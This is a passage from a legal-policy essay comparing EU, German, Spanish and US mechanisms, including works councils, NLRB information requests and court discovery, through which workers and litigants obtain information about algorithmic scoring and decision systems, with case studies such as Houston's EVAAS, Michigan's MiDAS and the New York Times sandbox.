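The list omits several things the call center union would want, including error rates, logs and the vendor contract. The evaluation partly makes up for this. The platform must involve workers' representatives in it. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent discriminatory decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. However, the platform carries out the evaluation itself, and the Directive doesn't prescribe a method.

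### Human review

Only a human may decide to suspend someone, close an account or do something equally harmful. That rule alone wouldn't prevent a symbolic review like the one the Amsterdam court found at Uber, so the platform must also have enough staff with the training and authority to overrule the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

The Directive's right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's, because a courier can use it for any decision made or supported by an automated decision system. She can also discuss the reasons with a contact person at the company. If the company suspends her or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She, or her representative where national law allows it, can then ask for a review, and the company must send a properly reasoned reply within two weeks.

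If the decision violated her rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. The deadline for a correction is two weeks from "the adoption of the decision", not from her request. If that means the original decision, a courier who asks for a review ten days after her suspension could still be waiting for a reply when the deadline passes. It would help if national laws clarified which decision is meant.

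### Consultation and the paid expert

Representatives of employed platform workers also have a right to consultation, meaning an exchange of views with management, when the platform plans to introduce a system or substantially change one. According to the Directive's recitals, this should happen before the platform decides, and representatives should receive the information early enough to prepare. The platform doesn't need their consent to go ahead.

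The representatives may choose an expert if they need one to examine the plan and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's proportionate expenses, though the government may limit how often representatives can ask for one. The Vilnius company would have to pay, but at a company using the same software with 200 couriers, the representatives might have to pay the expert themselves.

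Only workers count toward the threshold, and the Directive defines workers as people with an employment relationship. A platform with 3,000 couriers, all officially self-employed, could argue that it has no workers. Representatives of self-employed people, where national law recognizes them, can get the system descriptions, the impact assessment and the evaluation results, but only to protect those people's personal data. They have no right under the Directive to consultation or a paid expert. To make it harder for platforms to exploit this distinction, EU lawmakers added a presumption that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

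### Which states met the deadline

Governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements.

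The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Finland's government submitted its bill on November 5, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026).

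Eurofound's *Italian Decree-Law No. 62 of 30 April 2026 on Fair Wages* (2026) explains that Italy's April decree broadly matched the Directive's rules on employment status and algorithmic transparency but didn't implement everything. A second decree was due to take effect on the day of the deadline. Its draft added rules on consultation, human review and penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive*.

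The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that misses the deadline, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for missing the one for a directive on whistleblowers. But a fine wouldn't give couriers in Berlin any information about how an app ranks them, and for now their representatives have to rely on existing German law.

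### Germany's works councils

German law is already stronger than the Directive on some points, and it covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. The wider coverage matters because, as OnLabor points out, employers increasingly use algorithms to manage workers in warehouses, call centers and law firms too. German law gives these rights to the works council, which employees elect at their workplace and which is legally separate from a union.

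If the insurer's call center in Hamburg has a works council, the insurer must tell it in good time about plans to use AI in the agents' work and provide the necessary documents. Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before then, an employer could argue that the council should first ask the company's own IT staff, and the dispute could end up in court. The employer pays for the expert, regardless of the company's size.

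The two sides must still agree on who the expert will be, what the work covers and what it will cost, so a reluctant employer can cause delays. The employer might also deny that its software is AI, a term the Act doesn't define.

Under the works council's strongest right, which is much older, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Call scoring clearly falls under this rule. The Hamburg works council can therefore withhold its agreement until it understands the system, while the couriers' representatives in Vilnius can only give their opinion.

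But the rule doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024, Hamburg's labor court refused to stop a company from letting its employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so it wasn't monitoring them.

Employers generally can't withhold information that the works council needs for its work just because it is a business secret, but they can label it secret. Council members and their expert must then keep it to themselves and can be prosecuted if they reveal it. This avoids much of the argument that followed *Detroit Edison*, but council members have the same difficulty as American union officers in explaining their decisions to colleagues.

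All of this depends on employees having elected a works council. Well under half of private-sector employees in Germany have one.

### Spain's rule on algorithms

Spain created a simpler right in 2021 as part of its Rider Law. EUobserver reports that the law strengthened food couriers' status as employees and set rules for algorithmic transparency. The information rule applies to all employers and entitles works councils to learn the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job.

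At a call center in Madrid, the prompt could well count as "instructions" and the 70-point cutoff as a rule. Error rates fit none of the law's three terms. The law sets no date for disclosure and gives representatives no special right to an expert, so they may have to ask for the information and then interpret it themselves.

Spanish representatives must keep information confidential if the employer has a legitimate reason to give it in confidence. In exceptional cases, the employer may withhold an industrial, financial or commercial secret if revealing it would, by objective standards, hamper the company's operations or seriously harm its finances. Representatives can challenge the refusal in court. An employer might be able to withhold a vendor's prompt on this basis, but would struggle to show that telling the works council how many points a greeting earns could cause such harm.

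### What representatives have obtained

Little evidence shows how representatives use these rights, and most of it comes from food delivery. Glovo, the largest delivery company in Spain, kept hiring couriers as self-employed after the Rider Law, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes research that found only cosmetic changes at one company, and no penalties a year after the law took effect. That research was about employment status, which also affects access to information because couriers who aren't employees can't elect a works council.

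The unions CCOO and UGT had more success with Just Eat, which employed its Spanish couriers. In December 2021 they signed an agreement in which the company promised to share information about its algorithms and set up a joint committee to discuss them. The agreement doesn't show what the committee later learned, or whether any courier got better shifts as a result.

Italian unions won a case against Deliveroo in 2020, when a court in Bologna ruled that the company's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Deliveroo said it had already stopped using the system. A description of the system's parameters might have exposed the problem before couriers lost any shifts.

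In 2023, a court in Palermo found that Glovo's Italian company had engaged in anti-union conduct by not telling unions how its algorithm worked, and ordered it to tell them. Italy had already introduced a duty to disclose this information to unions, but they still had to sue to get it. Italy's opposition Democratic Party raised the same problem about the April 2026 decree, arguing in criticism available from Astrid that the decree recognized representatives' right to know how the algorithm works but gave them no means of enforcing it.

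### Objections about cost and secrecy

Employers can reasonably object to having to pay someone to criticize their plans. If an expert charges €1,500 a day and needs ten days, the €15,000 bill comes to about €60 per worker for a platform just above the threshold, and €3 per worker for one with 5,000 workers. That seems modest for a system that decides what people earn. The objection is stronger in Germany, where a company with 30 employees might have to pay a similar fee for a much less important tool. The company could limit the cost by agreeing on a narrower task, or by asking the vendor for documents that the vendor can reuse for other customers.

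The Directive's disclosure list has no exception for trade secrets, but it covers the main parameters, not the code or the exact formula. An employer might fear that a competitor will get hold of its methods once representatives have them in writing, though a rival delivery company could easily guess that lateness matters. Disclosing precise weightings makes it more likely that couriers will game their scores, but not if they raise those scores by turning up on time.

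Consultation under the Directive follows the EU's general rules from 2002, which protect secrets. Representatives and their experts must respect confidentiality, and an employer can withhold information in specific cases if disclosure would seriously harm the business. A platform could probably use that exception to withhold details beyond the list, such as a vendor's test data, but not the main parameters, though courts have yet to settle this.

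An employer might also say that its vendor won't reveal how the system works. Under the recitals, a platform has the same duties when an outside company runs the system. This is stricter than the Board's rule, which requires only a reasonable effort to get the information. A platform would therefore be wise to secure the information in its contract before buying the software.

### Comparison with the Board's approach

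| | The Board | Platform Work Directive | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually a union's request | Before use or a significant change, and on request | The employer's planning | A general duty with no fixed date |
| Content | Anything relevant to bargaining or a grievance | A fixed list and a regular evaluation | Whatever the works council needs for its tasks | Parameters, rules and instructions |
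| Expert | The union normally pays | The platform pays if it has more than 250 workers | The employer pays, and the law presumes a need where AI is involved | No special right |
| Secrecy | The employer must prove its interest and offer an alternative | No exception in the list, but some protection in consultation | The works council sees the secret and must keep it | Confidentiality, with refusal in exceptional cases |
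| Sanction | An order to supply the information | Fines as high as the GDPR's for data protection violations, and national penalties for others | Fines of up to €10,000 for not informing the council, which can also block monitoring technology | Usually fines of up to €7,500 |

The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large company could easily pay the German and Spanish fines and carry on as before, so the German works council's power to block a system is probably far more useful to employees than the fine.

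The Board's approach has an advantage for an agent who has already lost pay or been suspended, because her union can request the logs, test results and contract that the Directive's list omits. But the union has to know enough to ask, and the information may not exist. A European platform, by contrast, must write the description and carry out the evaluation even if nobody requests them.

An American union could combine the two approaches by bargaining for a clause that requires the employer to describe each new system before using it, evaluate its effects every two years and pay for an expert. The union would keep its right to request everything else.

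## Litigation: obtaining evidence about an algorithm in court

An American call center agent without a union has nobody to bargain for such a clause. If she loses a job or a promotion because of a scoring system, she may be able to sue. A lawsuit can get her more information than an information request, because a judge can order both the insurer and its vendor to produce evidence. But she usually has to file her claim before she can see that evidence.

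### Filing before seeing

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, send it written questions, and question its witnesses under oath. Either side can also serve a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on someone outside the case. In federal court, the information must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge weighs its likely value against the burden of producing it.

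| | Union's information request | Plaintiff's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Before a grievance, if the union needs to decide whether to file one | After she files a claim, and often only if it survives a motion to dismiss |
| Who must answer | The employer, which must try to get what its vendor holds | The other side, and outsiders who receive a subpoena |
| How secrets stay protected | The employer offers an accommodation | A judge issues a protective order |
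| Who sees the secrets | Usually union representatives | Often only lawyers and experts |

The plaintiff's biggest problem is timing. The barge workers' union in *Crowley Marine* could get a document to find out whether it had a case, but a plaintiff in federal court must first file a complaint with enough facts to make her claim plausible, or the judge can dismiss it. An agent who suspects that the software lowers her score because of her accent would therefore need some evidence of this before she could see any error rates.

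Some plaintiffs have gathered enough evidence to sue without access to the algorithm. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, then sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 the judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made his claim plausible. Two Black homeowners who sued the insurer State Farm relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. Call center agents could similarly start by comparing their scores.

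*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) includes both lawsuits. The study examines 13 cases or groups of related cases about AI and older automated systems. The researchers started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched court dockets, since judges often settle disputes over evidence in orders that are hard to find. They coded the cases for ten recurring arguments and problems. For example, a company may argue that a general description of its system is enough, or that a human made the decision.

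The researchers chose the cases for their significance, so the study can't show how often plaintiffs fail. But it does show that plaintiffs can fail to get evidence because they must justify their requests with information that only the other side has. Cen and her co-authors call this the "privatization of proof."

Mobley had this problem even after the court let his claim proceed. When his lawyers asked for data from bias tests, Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model," so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed out that Workday's own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Workday also withheld internal audits as legally privileged, and said that its customers controlled the records of who applied and what happened to their applications. The customers sent the lawyers back to Workday, whose servers held the data.

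Workday did agree to produce training data for part of the tool. That data can show what the software learned from, but not which applicants it rejected. The case was still in discovery in spring 2026. The Board's rule on unavailable information would have helped, because it requires an employer to ask its vendor for the records.

### Protective orders and expert-only review

A protective order lets one side see the other's secrets under set limits, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt. Documents marked "confidential" usually go only to people working on the case. A stricter label, often "attorneys' eyes only," keeps documents even from the plaintiff. For source code, the order may let only a named outside expert read it, after signing a promise of secrecy and on a computer without internet access.

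Such an order makes it hard to argue that a secret must stay hidden from everyone, so the parties argue about who may see it and on what terms. But the court might let only an agent's expert read the prompt, and an agent who can't afford an expert would then gain little from the order.

Even a good expert with access to the code may be unable to check a result, as a group of teachers in Houston discovered.

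### The Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by their students' progress on standardized tests, using EVAAS, a system licensed from the software company SAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that EVAAS compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average. The district used this difference divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, as an index. A teacher whose index fell below −2 got the worst of five ratings.

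If a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average, her index would be about −2.1 with a standard error of 1.4 and about −1.9 with a standard error of 1.6. The second index earned a better rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two fell into different rating categories.

In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over the next few years, 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left each year.

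SAS treated its formulas and software as trade secrets and refused to show them to the teachers or the district. The district didn't check the scores. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The union couldn't have used the information requests described earlier, because the National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover public employers.

The district gave teachers a general account of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from this information. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to check her own. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. Under a protective order,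 the union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking someone's property without a fair procedure, and many of the teachers had contracts that counted as property. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the chance to retest them. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position. He also rejected the district's argument that the score was only one factor, because the district aimed to remove 85% of low-scoring teachers.

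The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If a public agency makes decisions this important with a secret algorithm that people can't challenge, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." With this remedy, nobody has to decide how much a competitor could learn from the code. The agency can keep the vendor's secret, but it then has to stop firing people because of the scores.

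The ruling was a narrow victory for the teachers, because Smith allowed only the claim about fair procedure to go to trial and dismissed the others. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools," and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The teachers could therefore object that they had no way to check whether their scores were calculated correctly, but not that the district had chosen a poor measure.

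The case settled in October 2017. The district, which had dropped SAS in 2016, agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. According to the American Federation of Teachers, this in practice ended terminations based on the scores, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard. The Houston union has since sued over another evaluation system, but Texas AFT's *Changes in the Works for State's Teacher Evaluation System* describes a complaint about teachers' lack of input, not about a secret formula.

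The Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments, not private employers, so agents who answer phones for a state agency might be able to use the Houston ruling, but an insurance company's agents can't.

Disclosure is easier when the government builds the system itself. Idaho used a statistical tool to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and people sued after it cut their budgets. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs obtained the training data, the weight of each variable, and the inputs and outputs for each person. They also asked for records of accuracy tests, but the state had never run any. In 2016 the court ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly. The only secrecy dispute was over a questionnaire copyrighted by an outside publisher, and the court let people see the relevant parts under a protective order.

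### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement. One source of error was how it estimated income. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Quash Subpoena and Ordering Compliance* (2019) explains that MiDAS spread a person's income evenly over a three-month period. A woman who earned $6,500 before losing her job halfway through the period would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If she truthfully reported no income in the later weeks, the system could flag her as dishonest.

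MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online account, which she might no longer use. If she didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The state could demand up to four times the benefits she had received and take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Michigan's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings, and 93% involved no fraud.

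Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued several officials and three companies that had worked on MiDAS: SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. According to Cen and her co-authors, the companies claimed that the system's decision trees and business rules were trade secrets, but the court still ordered them to be produced. The source cited for the trade-secret claim is a request to seal court documents, so the companies may have been trying to keep the material from the public more than from the plaintiffs.

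The agency cited confidentiality laws to withhold claimants' files and a list of the roughly 44,000 people affected. Judge David Lawson ordered it to produce both. In his ruling on eleven claimants' files, he noted that their lawyer had said they would consent to their release, and that a protective order already covered the material.

The request for those files came from FAST, one of the vendors, rather than from the plaintiffs. FAST wanted them for its defense. It also asked the state for emails and project documents, and after eight months had received 11 emails. According to Lawson's *Order Granting Defendant FAST's Motion to Compel Compliance with Subpoena* (2019), the agency said that only one FAST employee's mailbox still existed. The agency had deleted some of the others years earlier and some in 2018, after related litigation had begun.

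The agency also estimated that checking state employees' mailboxes for legally privileged emails would cost $1.5 million. Lawson replied that a requester doesn't have to pay for this review, because the party holding the emails controls its cost. He ordered the state to produce the documents within three weeks and let the defendants question a state technology official about the deletions. An individual claimant would probably have had even more trouble getting records about the system than a company that helped build it.

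The parties also argued about how to search for and copy records. To find relevant emails, lawyers must choose whose accounts to search and which words to look for. The agency proposed copying claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, then printing and scanning each page. A defendant's lawyers thought a single database query could export everything. According to Cen and colleagues, the court held that the party that controls the data is mainly responsible for proposing whose files to search and which terms to use, and may not use its better knowledge of the data to obstruct the other side.

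That rule would be very useful in a case involving call center agents. Their lawyer might search the vendor's emails for "accent" and "bias" and find nothing, because the engineers wrote about "low-confidence speakers." The vendor knows which words its engineers use, so it should suggest the search terms.

The plaintiffs had less success with their expert, Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithms and racial bias. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2021), the plaintiffs named him in March 2020 without a full report, saying they still lacked critical information from the defendants. The court gave them four more weeks. They missed the new deadline and told FAST that he wouldn't testify, and FAST decided not to hire its own expert. In June they named him again, this time to rebut the defendants' witnesses.

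Lawson excluded Sandvig, who planned to testify that MiDAS was biased and couldn't weigh evidence. That was part of the case the plaintiffs had to prove, rather than a reply to the defendants' witnesses. Sandvig also hadn't supplied a proper report. The plaintiffs were partly to blame, and FAST had relied on their word. But a deadline for an expert's report is of little use if the expert is still waiting for the data. A plaintiff would be wise to ask early for a deadline that runs from the date the other side finishes producing its evidence.

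*Cahoo* settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared by four plaintiffs. A separate state-court class action against the agency, covering about 3,000 people, settled in 2024 for $20 million.

### The source code in *State v. Pickett*

An expert may get access only on terms so strict that the access is hardly useful. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyzes samples that contain several people's DNA. It calculates how much better a sample fits the theory that a particular person contributed to it than the theory that he didn't. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use such a result against a defendant, Pickett, and his lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the program's reliability.

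Cybergenetics offered articles, manuals and a supervised demonstration. It also offered to let an expert inspect the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and without electronic devices or internet access. The expert could take only handwritten notes, would automatically owe $1 million for a breach, and would need $3 million of insurance. Cen and colleagues report that in 2021 a state appeals court found these terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review.

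The court wasn't satisfied with the published research either. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven that were peer-reviewed. All the studies were older than the version of the program used in Pickett's case.

A validation study can also miss a mistake in the code. Reviewers of a similar program, FST, found undocumented code that left out certain locations in the DNA, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. The New Jersey court ordered production of TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, though the two sides later disputed the format and terms of access.

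Cen and her co-authors found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California court refused in 2015, reasoning that the defense's expert already understood the method from patents and articles. The three exceptions were *Pickett*, a federal case, and a case in Virginia. All three are fairly recent, and in each the defense could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

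Disclosure in one case can help defendants in another. Pickett's lawyers knew about the flaw in FST only because a federal judge had ordered the release of its code in an earlier prosecution. A protective order that permanently kept an expert's findings secret would prevent such help, so a plaintiff should try to keep the right to publish the errors her expert finds, even if she can't publish the code.

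*Pickett* gives a call center agent some support if she suspects a mistake in the code, but less if she suspects a learned bias, which a code review would miss. Her case is also weaker because she isn't facing prison, though even a defendant who is may not get access. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing Eric Loomis. The court didn't make the company disclose how it weighted the factors, but it required future reports to warn judges that the company wouldn't disclose this.

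### The *New York Times* sandbox

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that they had trained language models on its articles without permission. To prove this, the Times wanted to find its articles in the training data. OpenAI gave lawyers for the Times and the Daily News two virtual machines on which to run their own searches, an arrangement that became known as the sandbox. OpenAI did not hand over the data, and at first it did not search the data itself.

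OpenAI knew the training data and controlled the machines, but the newspapers had to search the data for their articles themselves. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, their programs and results disappeared from one machine. The Times said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the lost data, but without the file names and folders, so the newspapers could no longer tell from it where the models had used their articles.

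The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would do more of the work by searching for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that this will miss some copies. For example, neither search would find an article that another website had republished with every sixth word changed.

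A party can unintentionally hide evidence by limiting how its records can be searched. Suppose the insurer lets the agents' expert search its call logs on a company computer, but only by agent number and exact word. She can find every call in which someone said "sorry," but not the calls that the speech-recognition software transcribed with low confidence, which are the most likely to contain errors caused by an accent. Before accepting such a tool, the agents' lawyer should ask for a list of everything the logs record. The expert should also keep copies of her searches and results where the insurer can't delete them.

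The newspapers had similar trouble with ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduced their articles. Almost a year after suing, they learned that OpenAI hadn't been preserving the logs. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep them, although the company objected that this violated users' privacy. The parties agreed to end the general duty to keep logs in September, and in December the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized logs. In spring 2026 the case was still in discovery, and the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

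### A test for deciding what to disclose

Cen and her co-authors propose a three-step test for disputes like these. In the first step, a judge would deny the request for evidence if the plaintiff could prove her claim with what she already has, or couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.

The second step compares her request with a baseline, the minimum access she would need to reproduce the basis of her claim. The request passes if:

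(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access)

In a lawsuit over accents, the baseline request might cover the prompt, a sample of scored calls, and query access for testing paired recordings. Suppose its benefit is 60 and its risk is 10, a ratio of 6. If adding the source code and model weights raises the benefit to 70 and the risk to 50, the ratio falls to 1.4, so the larger request fails.

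In the third step, the holder can offer a less sensitive alternative, such as review by a neutral expert or access through a secure sandbox, as long as it would serve the plaintiff's purpose equally well.

The weak point is that a judge would have no reliable way to put numbers on these benefits and risks. The researchers also measure benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access herself. Model weights are extremely expensive to recreate, so they could count as very beneficial even if she could learn nothing about her score from them.

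The third step is more promising. Like the Board's rule on accommodation, it requires the holder to propose the alternative. Under it, Workday couldn't substitute training data for the records of who was rejected. But a judge would apply the test mainly to discovery disputes, so it wouldn't help an agent whose claim is dismissed before discovery.

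## Enforcement: refusal, delay and remedies

A union can ask for information without going to court, but if the employer refuses, the union may wait years for an order. A dispute over AI at The New York Times is still at an early stage.

### The New York Times requests

The Tech Guild, which represents tech workers at the Times and already has a contract, is one of the NewsGuild of New York's three bargaining units at the company. According to the union's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), the union wrote to the company on March 26, 2026, to ask about past, current, planned and contemplated uses of AI and their effects on employees and workflow. It asked again on April 22 and sent a final notice on May 6. The union says the company refused to respond each time.

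On May 21, eight weeks after the first request, the union filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge. In the grievances, the union accuses the company of breaking the Tech Guild's contract by using AI to monitor members' performance and by failing to notify the union. The charge concerns only the missing information. Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's committee on generative AI, compared this kind of monitoring to giving journalists an arbitrary quota of stories.

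In *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff* (Flood, 2026), a Times spokesperson disputed the union's description of events. The spokesperson said the company would answer the grievance through the normal contractual process and the information request "in due course," as it had with more than 80 others in recent years.

A company that has answered 80 requests can still break the law by delaying its answer to the next one. The Times may well need more than eight weeks to list every past and possible use of AI, but it could probably have named the tools that monitor engineers much sooner and said when it would provide the rest. The union's weakest claim is to information about "contemplated" uses, because the company may have nothing to bargain about until it has chosen a tool.

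The Times Guild, a separate unit of more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff, is negotiating a new contract. The NewsGuild says the company has also refused this unit's requests for information about AI, and that the union has filed a separate charge. That may not be the charge filed on May 19 in the NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2026), which alleges bad-faith bargaining and coercive rules. An older charge, in the NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2024), does allege a refusal to furnish information. The union filed it in October 2024, and it was still open in March 2026.

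Delay is especially harmful to the Times Guild because the union needs the information while it is bargaining. Its chair, Jim Luttrell, told Fox News that management agreed on what the protections against AI should be but wouldn't put them in a contract. The company blamed the union for the slow talks, saying it had waited 225 days for a response to its wage proposals. *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reported that there was still no agreement in September, when members protested outside the newspaper's gala.

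*The New York Times Company* (2026), the NLRB's docket for the Tech Guild's charge, listed the case as open in June and contained only the charge. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement or a ruling by early December 2026.

### What the Board can order

If the Tech Guild wins, the Board will probably order the Times to hand over the information, stop refusing such requests and post a notice telling employees about the violation. It won't fine the company. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger unions, points out that employers face no monetary penalties for breaking the National Labor Relations Act.

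The Act lets the Board undo the effects of a violation but not punish the employer. That limit is also why Crozer didn't have to produce its whole sale agreement. The Board can award back pay if a violation costs someone wages, but a refusal to supply information rarely causes a loss that anyone can calculate.

An employer also risks little by ignoring the Board's order at first, because it can be held in contempt only after a federal court of appeals has enforced the order. Uber, by contrast, faced a daily penalty until it complied with the Amsterdam ruling.

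### Four years at Exxon Mobil

A United Steelworkers local represents about 1,000 employees at Exxon Mobil's refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the local sent the company 42 information requests. The company left 38 unanswered and answered the other four late, according to Judge Mara-Louise Anzalone (2026) in *Exxon Mobil Corporation*.

Most of the union's requests were routine. It wanted payroll records, a personnel file, and the evidence against employees whom Exxon had disciplined for responding too slowly to alarms. Exxon took more than two months to supply the personnel file and more than five to supply one voicemail recording.

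The company had assigned Patrick Fields, who had just become a labor relations advisor, to answer the union's information requests. He admitted that he was inexperienced and colleagues sometimes ignored him. He asked the union's office manager for lists of the requests he hadn't answered. He had spent over six months trying to get staffing sheets from one department. When he told the department that the NLRB was involved, the sheets arrived within five minutes.

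A charge can therefore get results long before a ruling. But the union had to file 29 charges, and it still hadn't received most of the information when the case went to trial in late 2024.

Exxon argued that the union had made the requests in bad faith to harass the company. The union's president had admitted that he probably filed more than 100 grievances a year, most of them with an information request. Anzalone didn't think this was many for 1,000 employees. She cited an earlier case in which a union with 1,200 members had lawfully made 82 requests in 19 months. If Exxon thought a request was too broad, it should have said so and offered to work something out.

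She also ruled that the union had given up its right to bargain over changes to Exxon's shaving rule, which required employees to be able to wear tight-fitting respirators. Exxon still had to answer the union's questions about the new rule. An employer that does not have to bargain over an AI system may likewise still owe the union information about it.

Anzalone recommended the usual remedies. She refused to make Exxon keep a log of information requests or train its managers, because nobody had shown that it had a history of violations. She also refused to award the union its legal costs. Not requiring the log seems a missed opportunity, since it would have cost little and the company had plainly lost track of the information it owed.

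She issued her ruling on January 5, 2026, more than four years after the first request. One of the charges, which the union filed in February 2022, was still open in September 2026 pending the Board's decision, according to the NLRB's *ExxonMobil Fuels & Lubricants* (2022).

Other cases have moved slowly. A charge against the television station WPIX took 16 months to become a complaint, according to Judge Lauren Esposito, and one against The Washington Post took two and a half years. The dispute over personnel records in Puerto Rico was quicker, but the Board took more than two years from the request to decide it. These cases aren't typical, because most charges with merit settle. But the union can't count on a settlement, and an employer that expects to wait years for a ruling has less reason to offer one.

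### When the arbitrator decides first

The Tech Guild's grievances could reach an arbitrator well before the Board rules on the charge. The Board often puts a charge on hold if arbitration might settle the same dispute, and it may accept the arbitrator's decision afterwards. It has traditionally made an exception for charges about information requests. In *Acme Industrial*, the Supreme Court held that the Board did not have to wait for an arbitrator before ordering an employer to supply information a union needed to assess its grievances.

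Even with that exception, the arbitration can go ahead without the information, as it did at Detroit Edison and Borgess. The Tech Guild should ask the arbitrator either to order the company to produce the relevant records or to postpone the hearing until it does. If the arbitrator agrees, the union may have little need for an order from the Board. But if the union loses because it can't show what the software recorded, a later order from the Board may not reopen the grievance.

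### Rulings about systems no longer in use

A payroll record from 2021 is just as accurate in 2026, but an AI system may have changed several times by then. Developers often release a new language model within months of the last one, and a vendor can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. If the call center's vendor changed its model every six months, it would have done so eight times in the 51 months between Exxon's first unanswered request and the judge's ruling. The insurer could then obey the order by handing over error rates for a model it stopped using years earlier.

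Those figures would be of little use in bargaining, but they could help an agent the insurer suspended because of a score from the old model, if her grievance was still open and the records still existed. The Board can order an employer to hand over logs, but it can't restore logs that the vendor has deleted. In its first letter, the union should therefore ask the insurer to preserve the model version, the prompt and the logs, and to tell the vendor to do the same.

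### The Board's new majority

Politics explains only part of the delay. The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because the president's removal of Gwynne Wilcox in January left it one short of the three members it needs. But by then Exxon's union had already waited more than two years for a complaint and a trial.

Regional offices and judges could keep working, but in the fall a 43-day government shutdown sent nearly all of the agency's staff home. Its judges issued no decisions for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Law's *First NLRB Judge Ruling in Nearly Two Months Goes to Art College* (2025). In the Exxon case, the parties filed their final briefs in February 2025 and waited eleven months for the ruling.

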